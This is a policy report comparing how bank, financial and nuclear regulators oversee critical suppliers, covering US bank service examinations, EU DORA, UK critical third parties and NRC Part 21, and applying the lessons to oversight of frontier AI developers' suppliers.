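The Federal Reserve shares the power with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. The services named in U.S. Congress' *Bank Service Company Act* are mostly office work from the 1960s, such as sorting checks, calculating interest and mailing statements, but the Act also covers "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". The FDIC takes this to include data processing, security monitoring, system maintenance and internet banking, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025), an audit of the examinations.

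When a bank hires an outside firm for one of these services, its regulator can examine the work "to the same extent" as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulator can do this without designating the firm or having permission in the contract. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

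The regulators' authority covers only the services a supplier performs for banks. If Fellside processed a bank's payments in one building and trained AI models for a developer in another, examiners could inspect the payment systems but probably not the other building.

The regulators' power over a supplier that ignores them is less clear. For enforcement, the Act treats a "bank service company" as if it were a bank, but it defines that term as a company owned entirely by banks. Against an independent firm like Fellside, regulators would have to use other banking laws that reach contractors or the Act's general power to issue orders. They have taken such action before, as in April 2011, when they issued a consent order against Lender Processing Services, a mortgage contractor whose staff had improperly signed foreclosure documents.

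### How an examination works

Federal Regulatory Agencies' *Implementation of Interagency Programs for the Supervision of Technology Service Providers* (2012) describes how the agencies choose which suppliers to examine. The agencies find new suppliers through banks' 30-day notices, bank examinations, advertising and news reports. They can then carry out a "discovery review" to decide whether the law covers the supplier and whether it is risky enough to examine regularly.

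One agency leads the examination of each supplier. At least four weeks before a visit, the lead examiner sends the supplier a list of documents to prepare. The examiners meet the supplier's managers, test its controls on site, and discuss their findings with the managers before leaving. They rate the supplier from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), based on its auditing, its management, how it develops or buys systems, and how it runs them. A draft report is due within 45 days, and the lead agency has 15 more days to review it. The agencies may not charge the supplier for the examination.

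The 2012 guidelines call for a full examination every 24, 36 or 48 months, depending on risk, with a shorter review in between. The largest suppliers now get a full examination every year. The FDIC Office of Inspector General counted 173 examinations from 2020 to 2023: 55 of 16 "significant" suppliers and 118 of smaller, regional ones. Recent examinations of significant suppliers have included cloud services.

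The regulators choose significant suppliers by looking at how many banks they serve, how large those banks are and how many payments they process. They also consider how badly a failure would hurt the banks and how easily the banks could switch. One significant supplier may serve 10 banks and another more than 4,200. The selection resembles designation, but it only determines how closely the agencies watch a supplier they could already examine. The inspector general found the selection "highly subjective, poorly documented". The agencies were developing a more quantitative method, which the FDIC promised to start using by the end of March 2026.

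Few people see the examination results. The supplier's board receives the supplier's rating and the main findings. Regulators automatically send the findings to the supplier's bank customers only if the overall rating is 4 or 5. Otherwise, they usually wait for a bank to ask. They keep to themselves a further section containing confidential business information and their own risk assessment. A bank that is still choosing a supplier can't see the report, because regulators may give it only to banks that had a contract with the supplier at the time of the examination. This seems like a missed opportunity, since a bank can most easily avoid a bad supplier before it signs a contract.

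### Reporting a failure

Examiners may visit only once every few years, so the agencies also need to hear about problems between visits. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) created separate notification duties for banks and suppliers, and both had to comply from May 2022.

A supplier must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its service for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. The bank must then assess whether the incident has materially disrupted its own operations or probably will. If so, it must tell its regulator within 36 hours of reaching that conclusion.

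Suppose Fellside's payment system fails at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 11 a.m. its engineers determine that repairs will take all day, so Fellside must notify the bank as soon as possible. If the bank concludes at 3 p.m. that many of its customers can't make payments, it must notify its regulator by 3 a.m. on Wednesday. The final rule does not require Fellside to tell the regulator anything, though one commenter had suggested that significant suppliers report to the agencies directly.

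Several commenters argued that contracts already covered notification, and some wanted the agencies to leave suppliers out of the rule. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC agreed that many contracts did, but still imposed a duty to notify so that it would be consistent and enforceable. One commenter worried that community banks would have little bargaining power if they had to renegotiate their contracts. Because the duty applies directly to suppliers, small banks get the same warning as large ones. The agencies also said they generally won't cite a bank when its supplier fails to notify it, which is fairer than blaming the bank for something it wasn't told.

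However, the rule is about disruption, so if an intruder copied a bank's files from Fellside without interrupting its services, the rule would probably not require Fellside to tell the bank. Other rules cover stolen customer information. If AI developers' suppliers were subject to a rule like the one on disruption, it would miss most thefts of model weights unless it also covered theft.

### The Capital One breach

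In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied the personal data of about 106 million credit card customers and applicants of the bank Capital One. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud, where it had misconfigured a firewall. This let Thompson send a request through the firewall to an internal Amazon service that gives temporary credentials to programs running on a customer's machines. The service returned the firewall's credentials, and because Capital One had given the firewall more access than it needed, Thompson could use them to open the bank's stored files. The bank discovered the theft only in July, after receiving a tip by email.

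In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million for not properly assessing the risks before moving much of its computing to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the weaknesses. No bank regulator publicly penalised Amazon, the bank's cloud supplier. The OCC used its ordinary authority over the bank, so it could have imposed the fine without the Bank Service Company Act.

The regulators had authority over Amazon's work for banks and had begun to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019, after the theft of Capital One's data but before anyone had discovered it. Nothing public suggests that they noticed a problem. They would have had little reason to look for the faulty firewall settings, which were in Capital One's account, because an examination of a cloud company does not normally review how each customer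 has set up its firewall.

Amazon did control the internal service that provided the credentials. In October 2019 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate the company, arguing that its competitors already protected their customers against this type of attack. Amazon had said its systems worked as designed. In November Amazon released a safer, opt-in version of the service.

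An examiner who understood the weakness could perhaps have pressed Amazon to make that change before the theft. The change would have helped many banks at once, while the OCC's order corrected only Capital One. This is the best argument for authority over the supplier in this case, but it depends on examiners finding a design flaw that Amazon's own engineers had left in place. Any concerns examiners raised with Amazon would be confidential, so the public can't know whether they raised any.

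The 2021 rule would probably have made no difference, because the theft did not interrupt Amazon's service and Amazon apparently did not know about it before Capital One did.

### What the credit union regulator cannot see

Credit unions are lenders owned by their members. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), briefly had similar authority over suppliers. Congress granted it in 1998, when computer systems needed repairs before the year 2000, and let it expire at the end of 2001. The NCUA is now the only federal banking regulator without this authority, according to CU Times (2025), a credit union trade publication.

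In November 2023, an attack on a company that provided cloud and disaster-recovery services to credit unions caused outages at about 60 of them. Regulatory Report's *OIG report NCUA needs to mature its cyber threat info sharing processes* (2025) describes a review by the NCUA's inspector general, which found that suppliers did not have to give the agency information. The NCUA could not get information about the company from the other banking regulators either, because the company mainly served credit unions.

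The National Credit Union Administration has said that credit unions reported more than 1,000 cyber incidents in the first year of its own reporting rule, and that about seven in ten involved an outside supplier. Several credit unions can report the same failure at a supplier, so there may have been fewer than 700 separate failures. The November attack would have produced 60 reports if all 60 credit unions had reported it.

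CU Times (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that nine credit union service organisations, which are suppliers that credit unions own or invest in, caused more than $300 million in losses to the NCUA's insurance fund between 2008 and 2015. They also led to the failure of credit unions with more than $2 billion in assets. These losses show how much damage suppliers can do, but they do not show how much of it examiners would have prevented. The period included the financial crisis, when hundreds of banks failed even though their regulators could examine suppliers.

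In 2022 an NCUA official asked Congress for authority over firms that supply credit unions with AI, according to CU Times' *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022). MeriTalk quotes Mike Clements of GAO as saying that many credit unions and smaller banks rely on outside firms for AI models. In 2015 and again in 2025, GAO recommended giving NCUA authority over third-party vendors.

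Credit unions' trade groups have consistently opposed it. In 2015 one of them, NAFCU, called it unnecessary, according to CU Times' *GAO Backs NCUA Vendor Authority* (2015). The industry has argued that the NCUA can get what it needs from other regulators, and that credit unions would pay for the extra examiners. The first argument has some force for suppliers that also serve banks, but the November 2023 attack is a clear counterexample. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. The Credit Union Connection, an industry publication that also opposes the change, points out that the NCUA has only one board member and far fewer staff than before. It might therefore gain the right to examine cloud companies without having anyone qualified to do it.

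The NCUA itself no longer seems eager to have this power. Its previous chairman, Todd Harper, asked Congress to restore it, but his successor, Kyle Hauptman, told GAO that there were "risks to increasing the NCUA's power over vendors", according to America's Credit Unions' *GAO report finds NCUA lacks tools to aid AI oversight*. One risk the agency cited was that credit unions might get fewer or worse services, presumably because some suppliers would leave the market to avoid examination.

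### Do the examinations prevent failures?

There is good evidence that the examinations produce information, but no good public evidence that they reduce failures. The FDIC's inspector general was "unable to conclude" whether the programme for significant suppliers worked, because the FDIC had never set measurable goals for it. The FDIC most wanted to prevent a supplier's failure from bringing down one or more banks, but it had no measure of whether examinations made this less likely.

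Two financial trade associations told the inspector general that banks still struggled to get regulators' reports on their suppliers, and that the reports were out of date when they arrived. The FDIC has since told its staff to aim to answer requests within 45 days, but this doesn't help banks that don't know to ask for the reports.

The evidence for the 2021 rule is similarly thin. The agencies estimated that banks would report about 150 incidents a year, but admitted that they didn't know how many suppliers the rule covered and couldn't put a value on its benefits. But the costs look small. The agencies expected each notification to take $600 of staff time, even at $200 an hour, so the rule may be worth having if it occasionally stops an outage from spreading.

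Banks and credit unions both depend on outside technology suppliers, but only the banks' regulators can examine those suppliers. Comparing how often the suppliers fail might show whether examination helps, but nobody appears to have done this. The comparison would be difficult because many suppliers serve both, so an examination for banks may also protect credit unions. Credit unions also tend to be smaller and may buy from different firms.

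The regulators could use their own records, which include suppliers' ratings and, since 2022, banks' incident reports, to check whether suppliers with poor ratings later had more outages, and whether those outages involved weaknesses that examiners had already told the suppliers to fix. Comparing examined suppliers with unexamined ones would not be enough, because examiners choose the firms whose failure would do the most harm.

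## Direct oversight of critical technology suppliers to European and British finance

The EU and the UK both supervise some of the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. Both regimes aim to protect finance rather than to make AI development safer, but both cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent computing power to AI developers. They may one day also cover AI companies as suppliers to banks. American regulators can examine any firm that does certain work for a bank, but the European authorities must first designate the supplier.

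### How the EU finds a critical supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on technology risk in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. Another EU regulation sets a standard template for these registers (Elvinger Hoss, 2025), which makes them easier to combine.

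The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), three EU agencies that cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, say they collected data from the registers and then assessed suppliers with national regulators. The combined registers show how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no bank can see from its own contracts.

DORA's text, on EUR-Lex, sets four criteria that the agencies must consider. The first is how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets. The second is whether those customers include banks or insurers that the rest of the system depends on. The third is how far customers rely on the supplier for critical functions, including indirectly through a subcontractor. The fourth is how hard the supplier would be to replace. A supplier that many banks use but could drop within a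 week would probably not qualify for direct oversight.

The supplier has six weeks to respond before the decision is final. If it is based outside the EU, it must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may no longer use it. A supplier can also apply to be designated. DORA exempts some suppliers, including those that serve only companies in their own group.

### From inspection to penalty

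Each designated supplier answers to a lead overseer, the agency among the three that supervises the largest share of the supplier's financial customers, measured by assets. Suppose banks in several EU countries kept their records at Fellside Compute, and the agencies designated it. If banks held most of its financial customers' assets, the European Banking Authority would take the lead.

The overseer would send Fellside a plan every year. A team drawn from the agencies and national regulators could demand Fellside's contracts, security audits and incident reports, question its managers, and enter its data centre in Frankfurt. The team could inspect the company's data centre in Ohio only if the work there served EU financial firms, Fellside consented, and the American authorities did not object.

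If the team found the management network insecure, the overseer could only recommend a repair. It would have three months after the inspection to issue the recommendation, and Fellside would then have 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal. If the inspection ended on 1 March, the recommendation could arrive as late as 1 June and Fellside's answer as late as 31 July, and the network could still be insecure then.

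If Fellside didn't answer, or gave a poor explanation, the overseer would normally have to name it publicly. National regulators would warn Fellside's financial customers, who must take the risk into account. As a last resort, those regulators could order the banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

That last step is a serious threat in principle, but it is least believable against the suppliers that matter most, because suppliers are designated partly for being hard to replace. DORA also requires regulators to consider whether cutting off the service would endanger a bank's operations, and to give banks time to switch. Public criticism, or questions from several hundred worried customers, would probably put more pressure on Fellside than the threat of a ban that everyone knew would be painful.

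The overseer can impose a fine, but for a different kind of offence. Fellside would face a daily penalty if it withheld information, obstructed an inspection, or failed to report on what it had done about a recommendation. It would owe nothing for openly rejecting the recommendation. The maximum is

daily penalty = 1% × annual worldwide turnover ÷ 365.

For a supplier with a turnover of €100 billion, this comes to about €2.7 million a day. The penalty can run for up to six months, so the total could reach about €500 million, or half a percent of a year's turnover. Under NIS2, the same company could face a fine of at least €2 billion for inadequate security. The DORA penalty seems intended to make hiding documents expensive, and it is large enough to do so.

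The formula uses the designated supplier's turnover. In some cases the supplier is a subsidiary, such as Amazon Web Services EMEA, and the maximum could be much lower if the overseer counted only the subsidiary's turnover.

DORA also makes suppliers pay for their own oversight through fees proportional to their turnover, whereas American bank regulators can't charge the suppliers they examine.

### The 19 suppliers and the first year

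The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* names all 19 companies, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
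| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

The list includes most of the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. CoreWeave and SpaceX are not on it, presumably because few European banks depend on them. Financial regulators may therefore have no reason to oversee a compute provider that is essential to frontier AI.

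Outsiders cannot easily tell what the oversight has achieved so far. The agencies described their examinations as "upcoming" when they published the list. The supplier and its customers' regulators receive the recommendations, but DORA requires publication mainly when a supplier refuses to follow them without good reason or incurs a penalty. If nothing is published, the suppliers may be cooperating, or the examiners may not have finished.

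Oversight has not prevented serious outages. In October 2026 a Google Cloud failure affected several financial firms in Europe for hours, and in November Microsoft had a 24-hour outage. Both companies had been on the EU list for about a year and under the British regime since July. Nobody knows how many outages there would have been without oversight, so these two don't show that it is useless. The American programme, which has run for decades, is hard to evaluate for the same reason.

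### The British version

Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can recommend suppliers, but the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* confirms that the Treasury decides. Under DORA, the supervisors make that choice rather than a minister.

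The Treasury has used this power twice. Its first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five more on 17 November, including the payment companies Bottomline and Form3 and the financial technology firm Broadridge. The government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

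Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the three regulators can write rules that bind it. They can also enforce those rules, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The Act also lets them direct a supplier to do something or stop doing it, which is the biggest difference from DORA. British regulators could order Fellside to repair its management network, while the lead overseer under DORA could only recommend the repair.

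Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* reports that suppliers must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators. Under DORA, the financial firms report major incidents instead, and the overseer checks how promptly the supplier tells its customers about them.

| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
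| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| If the supplier's security is weak | The overseer recommends a fix | The regulators can order a fix |
| Who reports incidents to the regulator | The financial firm | The supplier, as well as the financial firm |
| Who pays for oversight | The supplier | Under consultation until 19 January 2027 |

The last row comes from Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regulators have therefore begun the work before deciding how to recover its cost.

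Britain also began designating critical suppliers without a full equivalent of DORA's registers. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* says that British financial firms must start reporting more detail about their suppliers in 2027. The Treasury relied on evidence it gathered for the purpose, which was probably enough to identify Amazon or Microsoft but would be less reliable for finding an obscure software company that hundreds of banks depend on.

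In Britain, the Treasury designates a whole legal entity, as Regulation Tomorrow explains, but the regulators supervise only the services that matter to the financial system. If a designated cloud company also stored an unreleased AI model, the regulators would have no authority over that service as such. They might still improve its security indirectly. If the company used one management network for all its customers, repairing that network for the banks would also protect the AI developers.

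DORA treats a supplier's customers outside finance mainly as parties that oversight might disrupt. Before the overseer issues a recommendation, the supplier can explain how it would affect these customers, and the overseer must try to avoid disrupting them. Google could object if a recommendation to Google Cloud would interrupt Anthropic's work, but the process gives Anthropic no way to ask for better security.

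### AI companies as suppliers to banks

At an event in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials said AI companies would probably join the EU list. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a Reuters report, quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank as expecting an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, said AI companies would become eligible as financial firms used AI more widely. Marc Andries, director of the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters they were likely to meet the criteria but gave no timetable.

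According to the report, concern about a few American technology companies is growing because of the Google and Microsoft outages. Denis Beau of the Bank of France warned that one failure could hit many institutions at once. He also suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security updates, because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws.

Andries added that AI companies were interested in joining. They would have to pay for the oversight, but they might gain from it. An AI company has to answer separate security questions from every bank it serves. Designation would not end those questions, but a bank might be more comfortable buying from a company that a public authority had examined. Designation could also spare the company some conflicting demands, because once a supplier has its yearly plan, national regulators need the lead overseer's agreement before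 they take measures against it.

Banks already pass some of DORA's requirements on to AI companies by contract. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* describes a statement that the European Supervisory Authorities issued on 31 July 2026 about the risks of frontier AI. The statement is addressed to financial firms and creates no new legal duties for AI companies. But banks must write certain terms into their IT contracts, including rights to audit the supplier and to be told about incidents. AI companies can use the statement to see what their customers are likely to ask about.

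Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on. None of the nine suppliers designated so far is mainly an AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows.

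Designation would give a financial regulator some insight into an AI developer, mostly into the parts that matter to banks. Suppose several large banks used OpenAI's models to detect fraud, and the European Supervisory Authorities designated OpenAI. The overseer could ask what would happen if the service failed for a day, how OpenAI protected the banks' data, and whether a bank could switch to another model. It could probably also ask how OpenAI tests new versions before the banks use them, since DORA covers a service's quality as well as its availability. Like an inspector under NIS2, it would have no reason to ask about the model's dangerous capabilities.

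The overseer would see even less of a model still in training. DORA's inspections cover systems used for, or contributing to, services for financial firms. An unreleased model on a separate network would fall outside them until a bank started using it or it shared systems with a model that banks already used. A developer that sold nothing to European financial firms would escape this oversight altogether, however capable its models were.

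### South Africa's question about shared models

On 1 December 2026, three South African financial authorities published a discussion paper on AI in finance. They want to know whether financial firms depend too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*). The authorities are considering a category of "systemically important AI service providers", modelled on the special treatment of systemically important banks, according to *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, Head Topics' summary of van Rooyen's article.

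This is still only an idea. The paper sets no requirements and proposes no policy positions, according to *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* (Mawson, 2026). Comments are open until 26 February 2027. iAfrica's *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports* says that the head of the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, one of the three, said in September that he wanted "principles rather than rules" because AI changes so quickly.

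The paper's concern is reasonable for a country where more than half of banks already use AI. According to Head Topics, most firms outside the largest banks that use AI for important functions depend entirely on outside suppliers and can't see how the models work. A small bank in this position may need more help from a regulator than a large one, because it can't test the model well or demand much from the company that made it.

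The authorities also ask what would happen if many institutions relied on the same model architecture or data pipeline. This could be a problem even if no supplier looked dominant. Two banks might buy fraud-detection software from different companies without realising that both products used the same underlying model. If an update made that model miss a new type of fraud, both banks would miss it at the same time. To find this dependence, a regulator would have to know which model each product used as well as who sold it.

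### A register for AI developers

A similar regime for frontier AI would start with a register of what each developer buys. The developers would have to fill it in, because only they know which supplier does which job. Regulators could reuse much of DORA's template but would need to replace some of its categories.

| Under DORA | For frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Financial firm | Frontier developer |
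| Critical function, such as payments | Training, storing model weights, running models for users, testing dangerous capabilities |
| Customers' total assets | Customers' computing power, with a separate measure for data suppliers and evaluators |
| Difficulty of replacing the supplier | Time needed to move the work elsewhere |
| Suppliers within the same group exempt from designation | Suppliers within the same group included |

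Suppose three developers have computing power equivalent to 1 million, 600,000 and 400,000 H100 chips, and rent 400,000, 300,000 and 300,000 of these, respectively, from Fellside. The first developer knows that it gets 40% of its computing power from Fellside. Only someone with all three registers could see that Fellside provides half of the developers' combined computing power, and that its failure would interrupt work at all three.

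Computing power would be a misleading measure for other suppliers. An evaluator may use little computing power and receive little money, yet a faulty test setup at one evaluator, Irregular, affected four developers. The register would therefore need to record what a supplier has access to, such as an unreleased model or an internet connection during tests. With that information, a regulator that heard about the fault from Anthropic in July could have worked out which other developers to ask.

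If AI law copied DORA's exemption for suppliers within the same group, it would miss in-house computing such as Google's.

A register of contracts would also miss some dependencies. A developer that listed Mercor as a supplier, for instance, might never have heard of LiteLLM, a free library that Mercor used. DORA partly addresses this by covering subcontractors, but whoever maintains a free library often has no contract with anyone. Developers could list the software they rely on most, though they would have trouble tracing everything their suppliers use.

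Someone would then have to combine the registers. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious candidate, since the Commission can already demand information from developers of general-purpose models, though requiring them to file a register every year would probably need new legislation. New York's AI office might be able to ask large developers for something similar, but neither office would automatically see the other's data. The three European agencies can combine registers from across the EU because one law covers all the firms that file them, but no single law covers an American developer's use of data centres in Texas, Frankfurt and Malaysia.

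Compute providers could also report their largest customers so that the regulator could check the developers' lists for omissions, but this would raise the same confidentiality problems as know-your-customer rules.

The European Supervisory Authorities need standard templates because they deal with a very large number of financial firms. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator could begin more simply, by asking each of them to name the suppliers whose failure would stop its work or expose its models, and comparing the answers. The regulator would have to protect the collected answers from theft.

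## Defect-reporting duties on suppliers of nuclear components

Under the American bank rule of 2021, a supplier whose service fails warns its customers, who then decide whether to tell the regulator. Suppliers to American nuclear power plants have a stricter duty. If a firm learns that a part it sold could cause a serious safety problem, one of its senior managers must report this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even if the firm has no nuclear licence. The duty comes from a 1974 law and a 1977 rule known as Part 21.

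### What a supplier must report

Part 21 covers "basic components", a term that eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (as of June 2026) ties to three safety functions. A part of an ordinary nuclear power plant counts if it affects the plant's ability to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside to radiation. An emergency cooling pump would qualify, but car park lights would not. The definition also includes safety-related design, testing and consulting, so a laboratory that only tests valves can have the same duty as the company that makes them.

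A reportable defect begins as a "deviation", which is any departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. A deviation becomes a defect if it could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that a faulty gauge made its valves look stronger than they were, and that they are weaker than the contract requires. This deviation is probably not a defect if the shortfall is slight and the valves are still far stronger than the plant needs, but it is a defect if they might burst during an emergency shutdown.

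The manufacturer has 60 days from documenting the problem to finish its evaluation. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days. Once it finds a defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30 days. If everyone used all the time allowed, the NRC would first hear of the defect about 69 days after the manufacturer documented the problem. Under NIS2, by comparison, a cloud company has one day to give its first warning. The longer timetable suits a defect that needs engineering analysis, such as a weak valve, but it would be much too slow for reporting the theft of an AI model.

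A manufacturer that does not know enough about the plant to judge the danger has five working days to tell its customers, who must then do the evaluation themselves.

The firm must state in its written report how many of the defective components it has supplied and where they are. Suppliers therefore have to keep a list of purchasers for ten years after delivery. A similar rule for AI would have required Irregular, which decided for itself whom to tell in late July, to name the affected developers to a regulator.

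Under Part 21, a director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC personally faces a civil penalty, in the amount set by section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act. Wilful violations can also be crimes. An officer who did not know about the problem would escape the civil penalty, which is presumably why the rule also requires firms to have procedures for telling their officers.

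### Contracts that the regulator checks

A separate rule, Appendix B to Part 50, sets quality-assurance requirements for plant operators, such as checking designs, calibrating instruments and correcting mistakes. Operators pass these requirements on to their suppliers by contract, and those suppliers pass them on to their own.

These are flow-down clauses, but the NRC sends its own inspectors to check whether suppliers follow them. In March 2025 they inspected a Flowserve pump factory in California. The NRC's *Notice of Nonconformance* cites the company for not following requirements "contractually imposed" on it by its customers or by plant operators. The NRC calls such a failure a "nonconformance" and uses "violation" when a supplier breaks a rule that binds it directly, such as Part 21.

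Suppliers must also state in their own purchase contracts when Part 21 applies. A subcontractor that receives a contract without this notice might not realise it has to report defects. According to the NRC's *The Vendor Times*, inspectors in South Korea identified a potential violation of this rule in May 2024 at Doosan Enerbility, which was making steam-generator parts for an American plant.

The NRC does not inspect many suppliers. In the year to September 2024 it carried out 17 supplier inspections and issued 18 nonconformances and three violations of Part 21. The following year it carried out 13 inspections and issued eight nonconformances. Its newsletters do not give the number of defect reports it received from suppliers. The NRC saw no industry-wide trend in the findings, but in 2024, for the second year in a row, it found software suppliers without an adequate quality programme. Software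 firms may therefore need more help than pump makers to adapt to this kind of regulation.

Plant operators do much of the routine checking of suppliers themselves. They share audits through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation, so a supplier doesn't need a separate visit from every customer. The NRC observed two of these audits in the first year and one in the second.

### The Creusot Forge records

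Creusot Forge, a French steelworks that AREVA acquired in 2006, made large parts for reactors in several countries. In late 2014 AREVA tested a part similar to one at the new Flamanville reactor in France and found a zone with 0.30% carbon, above the target of 0.22%. Excess carbon makes steel less tough. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, then asked AREVA to review the quality of the forge's work. In April 2016, ASN learned that the manufacturing files for about 400 parts made since 1965 contained inconsistencies, modifications or omissions. According to De Clercq, AREVA said in May that some documents might have been falsified.

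| Date | How information emerged | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | AREVA's own tests | Excess carbon in a part similar to one at Flamanville |
| 25 April 2016 | Records review requested by ASN | Irregularities in the files for about 400 parts |
| 28 November to 2 December 2016 | Joint inspection by regulators from six countries | Anomalies in some files on American parts |
| 7 December 2016 | Part 21 interim report | Formal notice to the NRC, with no sign so far of a substantial safety hazard |
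| 15 December 2016 | Request from the NRC | A list of American plants with parts from the forge |
| March 2017 | NRC inspection of AREVA's American company | Excess carbon unlikely in the American parts |
| March 2019 | NRC inspection at the forge | No safety concern in the American files sampled |

The customers' quality checks missed the problem for decades. One reason may be that, as the NRC found, the forge kept "marked" files whose contents differed from the final documents delivered with the parts. A customer could have checked its own paperwork carefully and seen nothing wrong. ASN later changed its inspections to take account of fraud, and had plant operators do the same when monitoring their suppliers.

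The NRC also knew about the French investigation before the supplier reported to it. It had published a blog post on the investigation in June 2016, six months before AREVA's *Interim Report of an Evaluation of a Deviation* (2016) arrived. That report came 226 days after AREVA informed ASN, but it may have met the 60-day deadline. The 60 days start when a firm finishes documenting a deviation that might affect safety, so the report was on time if AREVA finished documenting the deviation in the parts for American reactors on or after 8 October. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of AREVA Inc* (2017) reviewed the interim report and found no violation. AREVA had started with the parts for French reactors, which suggests that a supplier can leave some customers' files until later without breaking the rule.

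The NRC's authority was more useful for finding out which plants had the parts. Interim reports don't have to name the plants, so the NRC asked AREVA for a list. AREVA wanted to keep it confidential, but the NRC published it in January 2017. According to NRC spokesman McIntyre (2017), the list included 17 reactors at 13 sites that had components with Creusot forgings, some bought through other companies. No plant operator could have compiled the list from its own contracts. Being on it did not mean that a reactor had faulty parts or suspect records.

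Campaign groups led by Beyond Nuclear asked the NRC to shut down the affected reactors until inspectors had tested the parts. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* explains why the agency refused. The NRC compared the parts that might contain extra carbon with the shell of the reactor vessel. The shell is under more stress, is likely to have more and larger flaws around its welds, and loses toughness from radiation. Since research and experience show that the shell is very unlikely to fail, the NRC concluded that the suspect parts were even less likely to.

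The follow-up inspection in 2019 found that the forge, by then owned by Framatome, had informed customers of the deviations it could not evaluate itself. But *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Creusot Forge* (2019) notes that the forge's written Part 21 procedure left out many of the requirements for evaluating and reporting defects. The inspectors considered this minor because the forge had properly handled the cases they sampled.

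### What AI lacks

Part 21 is workable largely because the NRC and nuclear suppliers know which components matter for safety. When the rule began in 1977, engineers already had a good idea of what a reactor must do to stay safe, although some of the NRC's definitions needed fixing later. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991) describes amendments that clarified "basic component" and made the definition of "defect" consistent with a related rule. AI has no settled list of the components that matter for safety.

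A regulator could start by naming a few safety functions, such as keeping model weights secret and keeping a model under test away from real systems. Fellside's management network and Irregular's test environment would then be basic components. Mercor's training tasks are harder to classify, because they can change how a model behaves but nobody can reliably say in advance which tasks will affect its safety.

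AI also lacks agreed standards for what counts as a defect. Under Part 21, the first question is whether a product departs from the contract. Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding about internet access, so their contract's requirements may have been unclear.

Deciding whether a deviation is dangerous is more difficult. For Flamanville, AREVA made hundreds of measurements on three full-scale replicas and used engineering codes to calculate the risk of a fracture. A developer that finds 50 bad examples in a training set has no equivalent code for determining whether the resulting model is unsafe. A reporting law could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring suppliers to report specific events, such as the theft of model weights or a test model reaching an outside system, without first having to prove that the event created a substantial hazard. This would work better for security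 failures than for bad training data.

The small number of buyers also helps. Fewer than 100 power reactors operate in the United States, so the NRC can realistically trace a defective part to every plant that has one. Frontier AI already meets this condition, since it has even fewer developers than there are reactors.

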